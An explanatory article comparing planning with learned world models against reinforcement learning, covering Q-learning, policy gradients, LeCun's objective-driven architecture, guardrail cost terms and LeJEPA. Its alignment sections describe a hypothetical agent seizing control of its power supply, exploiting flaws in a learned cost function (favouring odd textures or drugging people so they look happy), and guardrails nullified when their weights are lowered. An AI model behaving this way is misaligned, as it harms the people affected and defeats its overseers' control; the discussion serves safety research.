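# Planning by simulating the world versus reinforcement learning in AI agents

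## Two ways for an agent to choose its actions

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays chess or a robot that carries parcels. Researchers build agents in two main ways. An agent that plans uses a model of its surroundings to predict the outcome of each option, then takes the option whose predicted outcome scores best. An agent that learns by reinforcement acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

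The two approaches developed in separate research communities, with different methods and vocabulary, and came together in model-based reinforcement learning. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) traces the principles of that field to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1967. Many systems now combine the two approaches, and how they do so affects how much computing an agent needs to make a decision and how quickly it responds when its task changes. It also matters to a safety dispute over whether capable agents of either kind would pursue a goal at people's expense.

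### The parts of the problem

Both communities describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next without the earlier history.

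For example, a courier robot leaves a depot with a parcel and passes three junctions, each with four exits. The state is the robot's current junction, and an action is the choice of an exit. The reward is 10 when the parcel reaches the right door and 0 at every other step. A real robot often sees only part of its state, for instance because its camera cannot see around corners. For such cases, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) replaces the state with the history of past observations and actions, or a summary of it.

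The agent's aim is a high total of reward over time, not a high reward at the next step. This total is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent plans or counts reward; the robot's horizon is three.

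A policy, written π, is a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. It may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. A value function estimates future return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Q is more useful for choosing actions, because the agent can just take the action with the highest Q value.

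Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. Under the best possible policy, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over possible next states. An agent with a correct model of its environment could solve this equation, called the Bellman equation, by calculation alone. Without one, it has to estimate the average from experience.

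### Deciding by simulation

A world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. For the courier robot, a street map is enough of a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrower and a wider use of the term. In model-based reinforcement learning, it often means a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward. In much of the recent literature, it means a general-purpose simulator that supports causal and counterfactual reasoning. Designers can write a world model by hand, for example by coding the rules of chess, or train one on recorded transitions.

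As Moerland and colleagues define it, a model gives the agent reversible access to the environment. The agent can start from the same junction repeatedly and try a different exit each time, much as a person can in imagination. In the real street, its access is irreversible, because once the robot has turned left, it must continue from wherever that leads.

The planner also needs an objective, the function by which it scores simulated outcomes. The literature on planning and search usually writes the objective as a cost, where lower is better, and a change of sign turns one form into the other. An agent that puts a world model and an objective to work at the moment of decision is an explicit planner. It runs a loop:

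1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose a set of action sequences, each as long as the horizon.
3. Simulate each sequence by feeding its actions to the world model one after another.
4. Score the simulated outcomes with the objective.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, and only that one.
6. Observe the state that results, drop the rest of the plan and start again.

Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. If the objective is a sum of rewards, then at step t, with a horizon of h further steps, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

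E[ R(sₜ, aₜ) + R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + R(sₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ) ]

where the world model supplies the states. Some planners add an estimated value for the last simulated state, to stand in for everything beyond the horizon. Step 6 matters because the real environment rarely follows the simulation exactly. By planning afresh from the state it actually reached, the agent keeps small prediction errors from piling up over the course of a long plan.

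The second step can be done in several ways. With few actions and a short horizon, the planner can list every sequence. Otherwise it has to sample. The crudest method is random shooting, in which the planner simulates randomly drawn action sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method improves on this for continuous actions such as steering angles. It draws a batch of sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, picks the highest scorers, refits the distribution to them and draws again.

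Fixing a sequence of actions in advance can lead an agent to a worse choice, as Murphy illustrates with a small example. An agent must go up or down twice. If it goes down first, its reward is 20 whatever it does next. If it goes up first, it lands in one of two equally likely states. In one state, a second "up" gives 30 and "down" gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Any fixed plan that begins with "up" therefore has an expected reward of 15, so the planner goes down. But an agent that went up could observe which state it was in before choosing its second action, and would always get 30. Replanning at every step does not help, because the agent has already gone down by the time it replans. A planner avoids this mistake only if its simulations account for the agent's later observations, which takes more computation.

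### Learning from reward

A model-free learner has no world model. It has experience, in the form of transitions: in state s it took action a, received r and arrived in s′. Q-learning turns each transition into a small correction of a stored value. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) print the rule in its standard form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

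The rule is the Bellman equation with one observed outcome in place of the average. The first two terms in the brackets add the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action now available, which gives a new estimate of action a's value. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. Reward enters the rule only as r, and it reaches earlier states only through the stored values of later ones.

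An agent that always takes the action with the highest stored value may never discover a better one. A common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest stored value.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network. The basic update, which goes by the name REINFORCE, is

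θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term, ∇ log π, makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The return Gₜ multiplies this term, so a large return makes the action much more likely, a small positive one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected return as an average. For a single decision, the expected return is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability π(a) times its return G(a), so its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a) G(a). Because ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ log π(a), that sum is the average of G(a) ∇ log π(a) over actions sampled from the policy. The agent can estimate this average by acting and recording the returns it receives, without knowing how the environment works.

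Murphy writes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge when a neural network or other approximation replaces an exact table. However, policy-gradient estimates vary widely from one run to the next, which slows learning. The usual way to reduce this variation is to learn a value function alongside the policy and scale each policy update by how much better the return was than expected. Methods that do this are called actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic.

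### One delivery, worked both ways

Suppose every exit the courier robot can take leads to a different place, so the streets branch like a tree. Then there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes, each ending at a different door, and one of those doors is the right one.

At the first junction, a planner with a street map simulates all 64 routes. Exactly one ends at the right door and scores 10, so the robot takes the first exit on that route. The planner simulates the remaining 16 routes at the second junction and the last 4 at the third. The robot delivers the parcel on its first day, after 84 simulated routes in all.

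A Q-learner keeps one number for each exit of each junction. The town has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 junctions, so its table holds 84 numbers, all of them 0 at the start. With nothing to tell the exits apart it chooses at random, and finds the right door on about one run in 64. Until then every update changes 0 into 0. When the robot at last delivers a parcel, the rule with step size 0.5 and discount 0.9 raises the value of the exit it took at the last junction:

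0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5

Nothing else in the table moves. The next time the robot passes the junction before and takes the exit that leads towards the door, it receives no reward, but it arrives at a junction whose best exit now has a value of 5:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

In this way, each run passes information about the reward back by one more junction. If the robot keeps to the successful route, the values along it change as follows.

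| Runs along the route | First junction | Second junction | Third junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The last row is the discounted reward from each junction, as the Bellman equation requires. From then on, the robot doesn't need to simulate anything. It looks up four numbers at each junction and takes the exit with the largest.

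A policy-gradient learner can update its choices at all three junctions after one successful delivery, because its rule multiplies each update by the whole return from that junction and doesn't require a neighbour's value to change first. In this example, the learner has one adjustable preference per exit, which a standard formula (the softmax) converts into a probability. Every exit starts with a probability of 0.25, and the step size is 0.1. The return from the delivery was 10 from the last junction, 9 from the one before and 8.1 from the first. A single update raises the probabilities of the three exits taken to about 0.48, 0.45 and 0.43, respectively.

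### When the address moves

Now the customer moves to another door in the same town, and the operator changes the planner's objective so that the new door scores 10 and the old one 0. With no other changes, the planner simulates the same 64 routes on the same map at its next decision, finds that a different route scores highest, and drives to the new door.

The Q-learner still has its old table. It goes to the old door and receives nothing, and the value of the last exit drops from 10 to 5. Two more failed trips reduce it to 2.5 and then 1.25. But the exits that never led to a reward still have a value of 0, so the old route keeps the highest value however small it becomes, and the robot leaves it only through random exploration. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the new door is behind a different exit of the first junction. The robot takes that exit on one run in 40, then faces two junctions where all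 the values are 0, so it reaches the new door about once in 640 runs. After that, the updates begin to build a new route the same way they built the old one.

The comparison assumes that the Q-learner's state does not include the address and that somebody tells the planner about the move. If the policy takes the address as an input and is trained on many addresses, the learner may reroute at once, provided that its training prepared it for the new one. The planning loop does not change the objective, so a planner that nobody has updated will keep driving to the old address, while the learner eventually corrects itself.

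Psychologists have long used the same manipulation, called outcome devaluation, to test whether an animal's behaviour is a habit or depends on the outcome it expects. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary rat in a maze with two turns and four goal boxes, worth 0, 4, 2 and 3. Someone places the rat directly in the best box, where the reward has fallen from 4 to 1. A rat with a model of the maze can combine this with what it has learned about the turns and will head for the box worth 3 on its next run, whereas a rat with only stored values must run the maze again, perhaps many times, before it changes its route.

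Adams and Dickinson published an important early experiment of this kind in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, the injected rats no longer ate the pellets. A day later the lever was back, but pressing it delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others from the start, although no rat had pressed the lever and then felt sick. Like the planner, they seem to have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Sutton and Barto add that this account is widely accepted but not the only possible one.

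In 1982, Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after the devaluation, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before, if anything more vigorously. It seems that one animal can use both methods and that practice shifts it from one to the other. The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that each method selects an action and the brain follows whichever is likely to be more accurate. In their account, the model is more accurate early in training because it chains together short predictions that take little experience to learn. The stored values become more accurate with practice, because they aren't affected by errors in the model or by the shortcuts that make planning feasible.

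### Direct and amortised optimisation

The two robots illustrate a more general distinction from Bayesian statistics, between direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation computes a new solution for each case. Amortised optimisation trains a function once, on many cases, and the function then gives a solution to each new case in a single step that takes little computation. In accounting, an amortised cost is one spread over time, and here the large amount of computation used in training is spread over every later use.

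Write J(s, a) for the score of action a in situation s. A direct optimiser faces one situation and searches for the a that makes J(s, a) largest. An amortised optimiser starts from a set of situations with good answers a⋆(s), and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so as to minimise the average of

L( f(s; φ), a⋆(s) )

where L measures how far the function's answer lies from the good one. When a new situation arrives, the system evaluates f and searches for nothing. In the courier's town, the planner simulates 84 routes for every parcel, today and every other day. The trained Q-learner compares 12 stored numbers per parcel, after a long and mostly fruitless apprenticeship.

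Reinforcement learning fits this scheme, except that the learner isn't given the good answers and has to construct substitutes from experience. In Q-learning, the substitute is the fresh estimate in the brackets, which includes stored values that may be wrong. In policy-gradient methods, it is the return from whatever actions the agent happened to try.

The two kinds of optimiser also fail for different reasons. A direct optimiser, such as a planner, is limited mainly by its computing budget and the accuracy of its world model. With more computing it can search further, until it finds the best answer that its model and objective allow. An amortised optimiser, such as a trained policy, is limited mainly by the range of its experience. More computing helps it fit its training cases more closely, but if those cases contain no good answer for the situation at hand, its success depends on how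 well the learned function generalises from them.

Designers can use the same scoring function to build either kind of agent. Suppose they have a program that grades written answers. They can have a system generate sixteen answers to each question and keep the one with the highest grade, which is direct optimisation over a small set. Or they can use the grades as rewards during training, after which the system writes one answer without the grader.

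### A way of training and a way of deciding

An agent can use both reinforcement learning, which is a way of training it, and planning, which is a way of deciding what to do, though people often talk about them as alternatives. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learns from the results of its chess games how promising a position is, and still searches through possible moves before it plays.

The broad use of "planning" adds to the confusion. Sutton and Barto apply the word to any process that computes a policy from a model, whether or not the agent is about to act. Murphy separates planning at decision time from background planning, in which the agent generates imaginary experience with its model and trains a policy on it. The agent can then follow that policy without simulating anything. The slides from McGill University describe a planning method that closely resembles reinforcement learning.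 It picks a state and an action at random, uses a model to predict what would follow, and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the prediction. The calculation differs from the courier robot's only in where the experience comes from.

Moerland and colleagues classify the methods by whether the agent has a model it can query at will and whether its solution is global or local. A global solution is a policy or value function that covers all states, while the agent works out a local one for the current state and then discards it. Planning uses a model and a local solution. Under their definition, reinforcement learning uses a global solution, and it is model-based if it also uses a model. An agent that learns a world model from data but keeps no policy or value function counts as a planner.

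| System | Separate world model | Trained policy or value function | How it picks an action | Where reward or objective enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure planner | Yes, hand-written or learned | No | Simulates and scores action sequences | The objective scores outcomes at every decision |
| Model-free learner | No | Yes | Applies its policy or takes the highest stored value | Reward adjusts the policy or values in training |
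| Model-based learner | Yes, hand-written or learned | Yes | Applies its policy, searches with the model, or both | Reward drives training, and may also score simulated outcomes |
| Language model | None that designers built | Yes, a policy over pieces of text | Computes a probability for each possible next piece and draws one | Reward, where designers use it, adjusts the policy after imitation learning |

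A language model's state is the text so far and its action is the next piece of text, so in form it is a thoroughly amortised policy. Its row in the table describes only what its designers built. A large network may have formed components in training that predict consequences or compare options, so it may contain a planner even though its designers didn't include one. The row also leaves out any software wrapped around the model. A program that gets several plans from a language model, simulates and scores each one, and carries out the first step of the best is an explicit planner that uses a trained policy to propose plans.

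## The case for planning with a world model and a designed objective

Yann LeCun argues that a planner should be the core of an agent, with trained policies in a supporting role. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He described his design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), and later named the approach objective-driven AI. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the agent's estimates of future cost.

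### Three arguments for planning

LeCun's first argument is that planning can handle new tasks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he describes planning as choosing a target state and computing the actions that lead to it, which people do even in situations they have never faced. He says a language model needs training for every kind of situation it may face. Developers can pay experts to write example answers to common questions, but uncommon questions are endless, and the model may fail at something basic when answering them.

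A planner can pursue a new objective with the same world model, as the courier robot does when it uses the same map to find a route to a new address. This works only where the map covers the route. LeCun writes that the quality of a world model depends greatly on the diversity of the state sequences in its training, so a planner needs relevant experience too. But that experience does not have to come from the task at hand, because knowing how the streets connect helps with every delivery.

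The second argument is that learning from reward takes too many trials. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly. LeCun argues that the adolescent already knows how heavy objects move, mostly from watching them. In the Harvard lecture, he estimated that a child takes in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data in the first four years, based on two million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes per second over 16,000 waking hours. That is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model of the time. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision looks much like the next, but the estimate shows how much an agent might learn before its first trial.

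Real-world trials are also inefficient because the agent can't calculate how its cost function would change if it turned the wheel slightly further. It has to try several angles and compare the results, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. If the world model and the cost function are neural networks, the agent can calculate the slope of the cost with respect to each action and adjust the action before it moves.

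Suppose a robot at position 0 on a line must reach position 10. Its model predicts that a move of length a takes it to position a, and its cost is (a − 10)². The slope of the cost is 2(a − 10), which is −20 at a = 0, so a longer move would lower the cost. Before moving, the robot can repeatedly change a by a quarter of the slope in the downhill direction, so that its planned move becomes 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10.

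LeCun's third argument is about how designers control an agent's behaviour. They can program the behaviour directly, define an objective and let the agent find actions that satisfy it, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from an expert's actions. He considers defining an objective easier than programming a complete behaviour, and more robust because the agent can adapt when conditions change.

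LeCun contrasts this with language models, which produce one piece of text after another without optimising the answer as a whole. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37 per cent. In 2024 he concluded that nobody could make such models reliably factual or controllable without a major redesign. However, the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and a model that checks and revises its work can. By 2026 he acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but in the conversation with Manyika he called this a very primitive form of search. He wants the agent to search in an abstract, continuous space instead of among strings of text.

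### The architecture

LeCun's agent has six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator. The configurator adjusts the other five for the task at hand. The agent plans by model-predictive control, except that, as LeCun notes, it learns its world model and part of its cost function. The perception module encodes the current observation x as a list of numbers, s[0] = Enc(x), from which the world model predicts later states:

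s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The actor revises its proposed actions to reduce the total cost of these states. It uses slopes, as in the example above, or a search method if the actions are discrete or the cost changes abruptly.

The world is only partly predictable, so the world model takes a latent variable as an extra input, and different values of it produce different plausible futures. A driver at an intersection may slow down because in one plausible future another car fails to stop. The planner can sample several values and choose actions that do well on average or in the worst case.

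The cost module adds two kinds of term:

C(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + … + uₖ ICₖ(s) + v₁ TC₁(s) + … + vₗ TCₗ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which designers write and the agent's learning cannot change. For a robot, they might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when nearby people are happy. The TC terms make up the critic, a trained estimate of future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, then adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state.

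The critic in LeCun's agent is a value function with its sign reversed. LeCun's colloquium slides (2022) describe it as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning. That makes the agent a model-based reinforcement learner by Moerland and colleagues' definition, so LeCun's advice to abandon reinforcement learning applies mainly to learning by trial and error in the real environment.

His agent also has a policy. Planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one complex task at a time. The agent therefore uses amortised optimisation to train the policy, minimising the difference between the policy's actions and those the planner found. The policy can later act alone or give the planner a good first proposal to improve.

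### Predictions without the details

A camera image contains millions of numbers, and most of what changes between two images is irrelevant to a robot's task. A model that predicts the next image in full must predict the irrelevant details too, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A text model can give a probability to each possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible video frames.

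LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns observations into representations, and a predictor network predicts the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Training adjusts both networks, so the encoder can drop details that the predictor cannot anticipate. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules.

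In this kind of training, the encoder can map every observation to the same numbers, which makes the predictor always right but the representation useless. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy, VICReg, adds training terms that make each number in the representation vary across observations and keep the numbers from duplicating one another.

Abstraction also helps with long plans, which are hard to find because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length. LeCun illustrates planning at several levels with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The highest level predicts in coarse steps and minimises the distance to Paris. Its plan includes being at the airport, which becomes the objective of the level below. That level plans to go down to the street and take a taxi, and lower levels plan how to get through doors and around obstacles. Each level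 plans only a few steps, and higher levels can look further ahead because they predict less detail. In 2024 LeCun said that training such a hierarchy was work in progress on toy problems.

### Guardrails as terms in the cost

A guardrail in LeCun's design is a fixed cost term that penalises unsafe states. The task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, while the guardrail applies to every state along the way:

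F = T(s[end]) + w × (G(s[1]) + … + G(s[end]))

Here T is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost of a single state and w is the guardrail's weight. Suppose the courier robot must reach a door on the far side of a playground. T is the robot's distance from the door in metres at the end of the plan, and G is the number of people within a metre of it at each step. The planner has simulated three plans.

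| Plan | Final distance (m) | Close passes | F with w = 0 | F with w = 1 | F with w = 5 | F with w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the playground | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 150 |
| Go around it | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| Wait at the gate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Adding a guardrail with a weight of 5 makes the robot go around the playground instead of crossing it, without retraining or any change to its world model or task. This is the strongest point in favour of a designed objective. To get the same change from a trained policy, designers would have to penalise close passes in further training and hope that the new behaviour generalised to other playgrounds.

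The example also shows how much the robot's behaviour depends on the guardrail's weight. At a weight of 1, the robot still drives through the children despite the guardrail. It goes around them for any weight between 2 and 26, and above 26 it stays at the gate. A guardrail of this form adds a finite penalty for unsafe states, so the planner accepts them whenever the task is worth more than the penalty. Designers could make the penalty infinite, but then no plan is acceptable if the planner predicts some risk in every one. The guardrail also acts only on what the world model predicts. If the model does not predict that a child will run into the robot's path, G is 0 for that step. A planner may even favour plans whose risks its model fails to predict, and LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

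The architecture itself creates another difficulty. LeCun requires intrinsic costs to be immutable, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among these costs. But in the 2022 design the configurator sets the weights u₁ to uₖ so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. If the configurator could lower a guardrail's weight from 5 to 1, the robot would go back to crossing the playground, even though the guardrail function had not changed. A reliable guardrail therefore needs a fixed weight as well as a fixed function, and the weights of competing terms need limits too.

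### When a learned representation supports planning

A planner that works with learned representations needs accurate predictions, and it also needs the distances between representations to correspond to distances in the world. It uses the distances between representations to measure progress, so if they don't correspond, the path it calculates as shortest may be a detour. Researchers have trained JEPAs on images and on video, including Meta's V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The more recent LeWorldModel extends the method to predictions that depend on actions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) worked out conditions under which this kind of training recovers the true state of the world.

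They assume that the world has hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown process turns these into observations, and the encoder turns the observations into representations. Together, these two steps form a function h. At best, h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so the learned space preserves every distance in the true one.

LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, trains the encoder to give related observations, such as two nearby video frames, similar representations. It also trains the encoder to make all the representations together follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. This second requirement prevents collapse, because if all the representations were identical, their distribution would have no width.

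If the hidden variables are also Gaussian, the encoder that best meets these aims is a linear function of them. Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation ρ between one observation and the next. A linear function of the variable keeps the correlation ρ, while a quadratic component has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any curvature therefore makes successive representations less alike.

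Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds where the hidden variables evolve independently, keep the same distribution over time and change by a predictable amount plus noise. In these worlds, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best encoder is guaranteed to be linear. They also prove a bound on the error when training meets its two aims only approximately.

The planning theorem builds on this recovery. If h(z) = Qz and a rotation leaves the costs unchanged, the lowest-cost plan in the learned space has the same actions and cost as the lowest-cost plan in the true space. This holds because Q maps every real trajectory to a learned one of equal cost, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Distance to a goal meets the condition on costs as long as the encoder also encodes the goal.

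Many guardrails do not meet it. A rule that one joint must stay below a set angle depends on a single direction in the true space, and the theorem does not specify where that direction lies in the learned space. Designers would have to find it first, for instance by fitting a linear function to examples with known joint angles. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows how each action changes the state, which a real agent would have to learn.

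In simulations, LeJEPA recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues measured this by R², the share of variation that a linear function accounts for, where 1 is complete recovery. R² stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 hidden variables. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096, but returned to 0.999 when the researchers increased the number of examples per training step from 256 to 1,024.

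The test closest to robotics used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The encoder received only images of the arm. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95. When they instead trained the encoder on 10,000 episodes of an arm controlled by a reinforcement-learning policy, the true angles explained at most half of the variation in the representation. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, but the results were uneven. With observations one frame apart, R² was 0.71 for the first joint and about zero for the second. With observations eight frames apart, it was 0.80 and 0.78.

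The researchers then planned movements between 30 random pairs of start and goal positions. Each plan was a straight line in the learned space, which they converted back into arm positions by finding the nearest recorded images. Plans from the encoder trained on Gaussian data were statistically indistinguishable from plans made with the true joint angles, while those from the policy-trained encoder took longer paths. Across all the encoders, those that recovered the joint angles better tended to produce shorter paths. This supports the planning theorem, but it is a modest test of LeCun's architecture because the planner only drew straight lines and did not use a learned predictor to search over actions.

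The result with recorded episodes bears on his second argument. A policy that pursues a goal visits a narrow range of states, but the arm's joint limits and unequal joint speeds violated other assumptions, so the experiment does not isolate a single cause. Klindt and colleagues recommend training data from exploration that resembles a random walk. This is easy in a simulator, but for a physical robot, random movement is the kind of expensive and dangerous interaction that LeCun hopes to avoid by learning from observation. Videos of people at work may not solve the problem, because people also pursue goals.

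### Byrnes's objection to the cost function

Even a perfect world model does not determine what the agent should minimise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on designing the motivations of brain-like AI, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give a highly capable agent good motives. He also argues that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on the subject.

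Byrnes begins with the cost function's terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that minimises the risk of an empty battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to control its situation. He argues that removing the three terms would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential to learning, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive. He argues that treating the agent well would not be enough either, because kind treatment does not make an agent value kindness unless something in its cost function already does.

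He then considers the social terms. The paper gives no concrete version of them, so he proposes one. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on whether anyone nearby is happy, whether anyone is in pain, and whether someone is praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings. The designers then freeze the network and install it as an intrinsic cost.

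According to Byrnes, this could fail in two places. The frozen network must judge situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic must estimate future costs for plans unlike any the agent has carried out. Errors in either matter more in a planner than in a passive classifier, because the planner searches for whatever scores best, including cases where the score is wrong. The agent might find that films of happy people lower its cost, and then that certain odd textures in a film lower it much further. Or it might confine people to beds and keep them on heroin, because they would then appear happy and thank it. Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to expect better outcomes, not that these particular ones would occur.

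A commenter on the post objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network generalise, but that people would then have to label representations they cannot interpret. He also asked how a cost function can stay fixed while its input representations keep changing. The LeJEPA theorem is relevant here because it guarantees recovery only up to a rotation. Two equally good encoders may therefore store the same joint angle in different directions, and a frozen cost fitted to one could give wrong costs when used with the other.

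LeCun gave general answers on safety in the Harvard lecture, the year after Byrnes's post, although he did not present them as a reply. He expects researchers to solve alignment through trial and error and tests in isolated systems, and he compares designing objectives to writing laws. He thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, so people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He also listed learning the cost function as an open problem, and suggested training it to give low costs to behaviour that people have demonstrated.

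These answers address only part of the objection. In Byrnes's examples, the agent seeks control as a means to a full battery, so his argument does not require a desire to dominate. Testing would expose a cost function that fails in the test environment, but he is concerned about plans that become available only to a more capable agent in a wider world. One possible remedy is to penalize plans that lead into unfamiliar states, where the model and the cost are least reliable. Byrnes sees some promise in this idea but warns that the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning and inventing.

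The objection is weaker for simpler machines. A factory robot arm has sensors for force and temperature, and its designers can put limits on those readings into the cost function. The general assistant LeCun envisages would need a cost function that tracks what is good for the people around it, and neither his 2022 paper nor the lecture specifies one.

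## The case for training agents by reward

Richard Sutton and David Silver want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, led the reinforcement-learning team at Google DeepMind and the work on its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Like LeCun, both doubt that language models trained on human text are enough. But they want reward to drive learning and don't expect designers to specify in detail what the agent should pursue.

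### Computation and built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when successful programs combined search with learning from self-play.

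Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually outperform others. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. He thinks designers should build agents that can make discoveries themselves, without building in what the designers have already discovered.

Search in chess is a form of planning, so the essay supports part of LeCun's design. It counts against the parts that designers would write by hand, especially the intrinsic costs. It offers less support for training by reward, because two of its main examples, speech recognition and computer vision, improved mostly through learning from recorded data.

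### What "Reward is enough" claims

Two years later, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, made the argument for reward. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent has these abilities because they help it to collect reward from its environment. For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. It needs perception, memory and social intelligence to do this well, but none of them has to be set as a separate goal.

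The paper distinguishes the reward-is-enough hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues any one such goal. It is also meant to be stronger than the observation that designers can produce a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. They argue that in a world as complex as ours, an agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company to collect pebbles very well.

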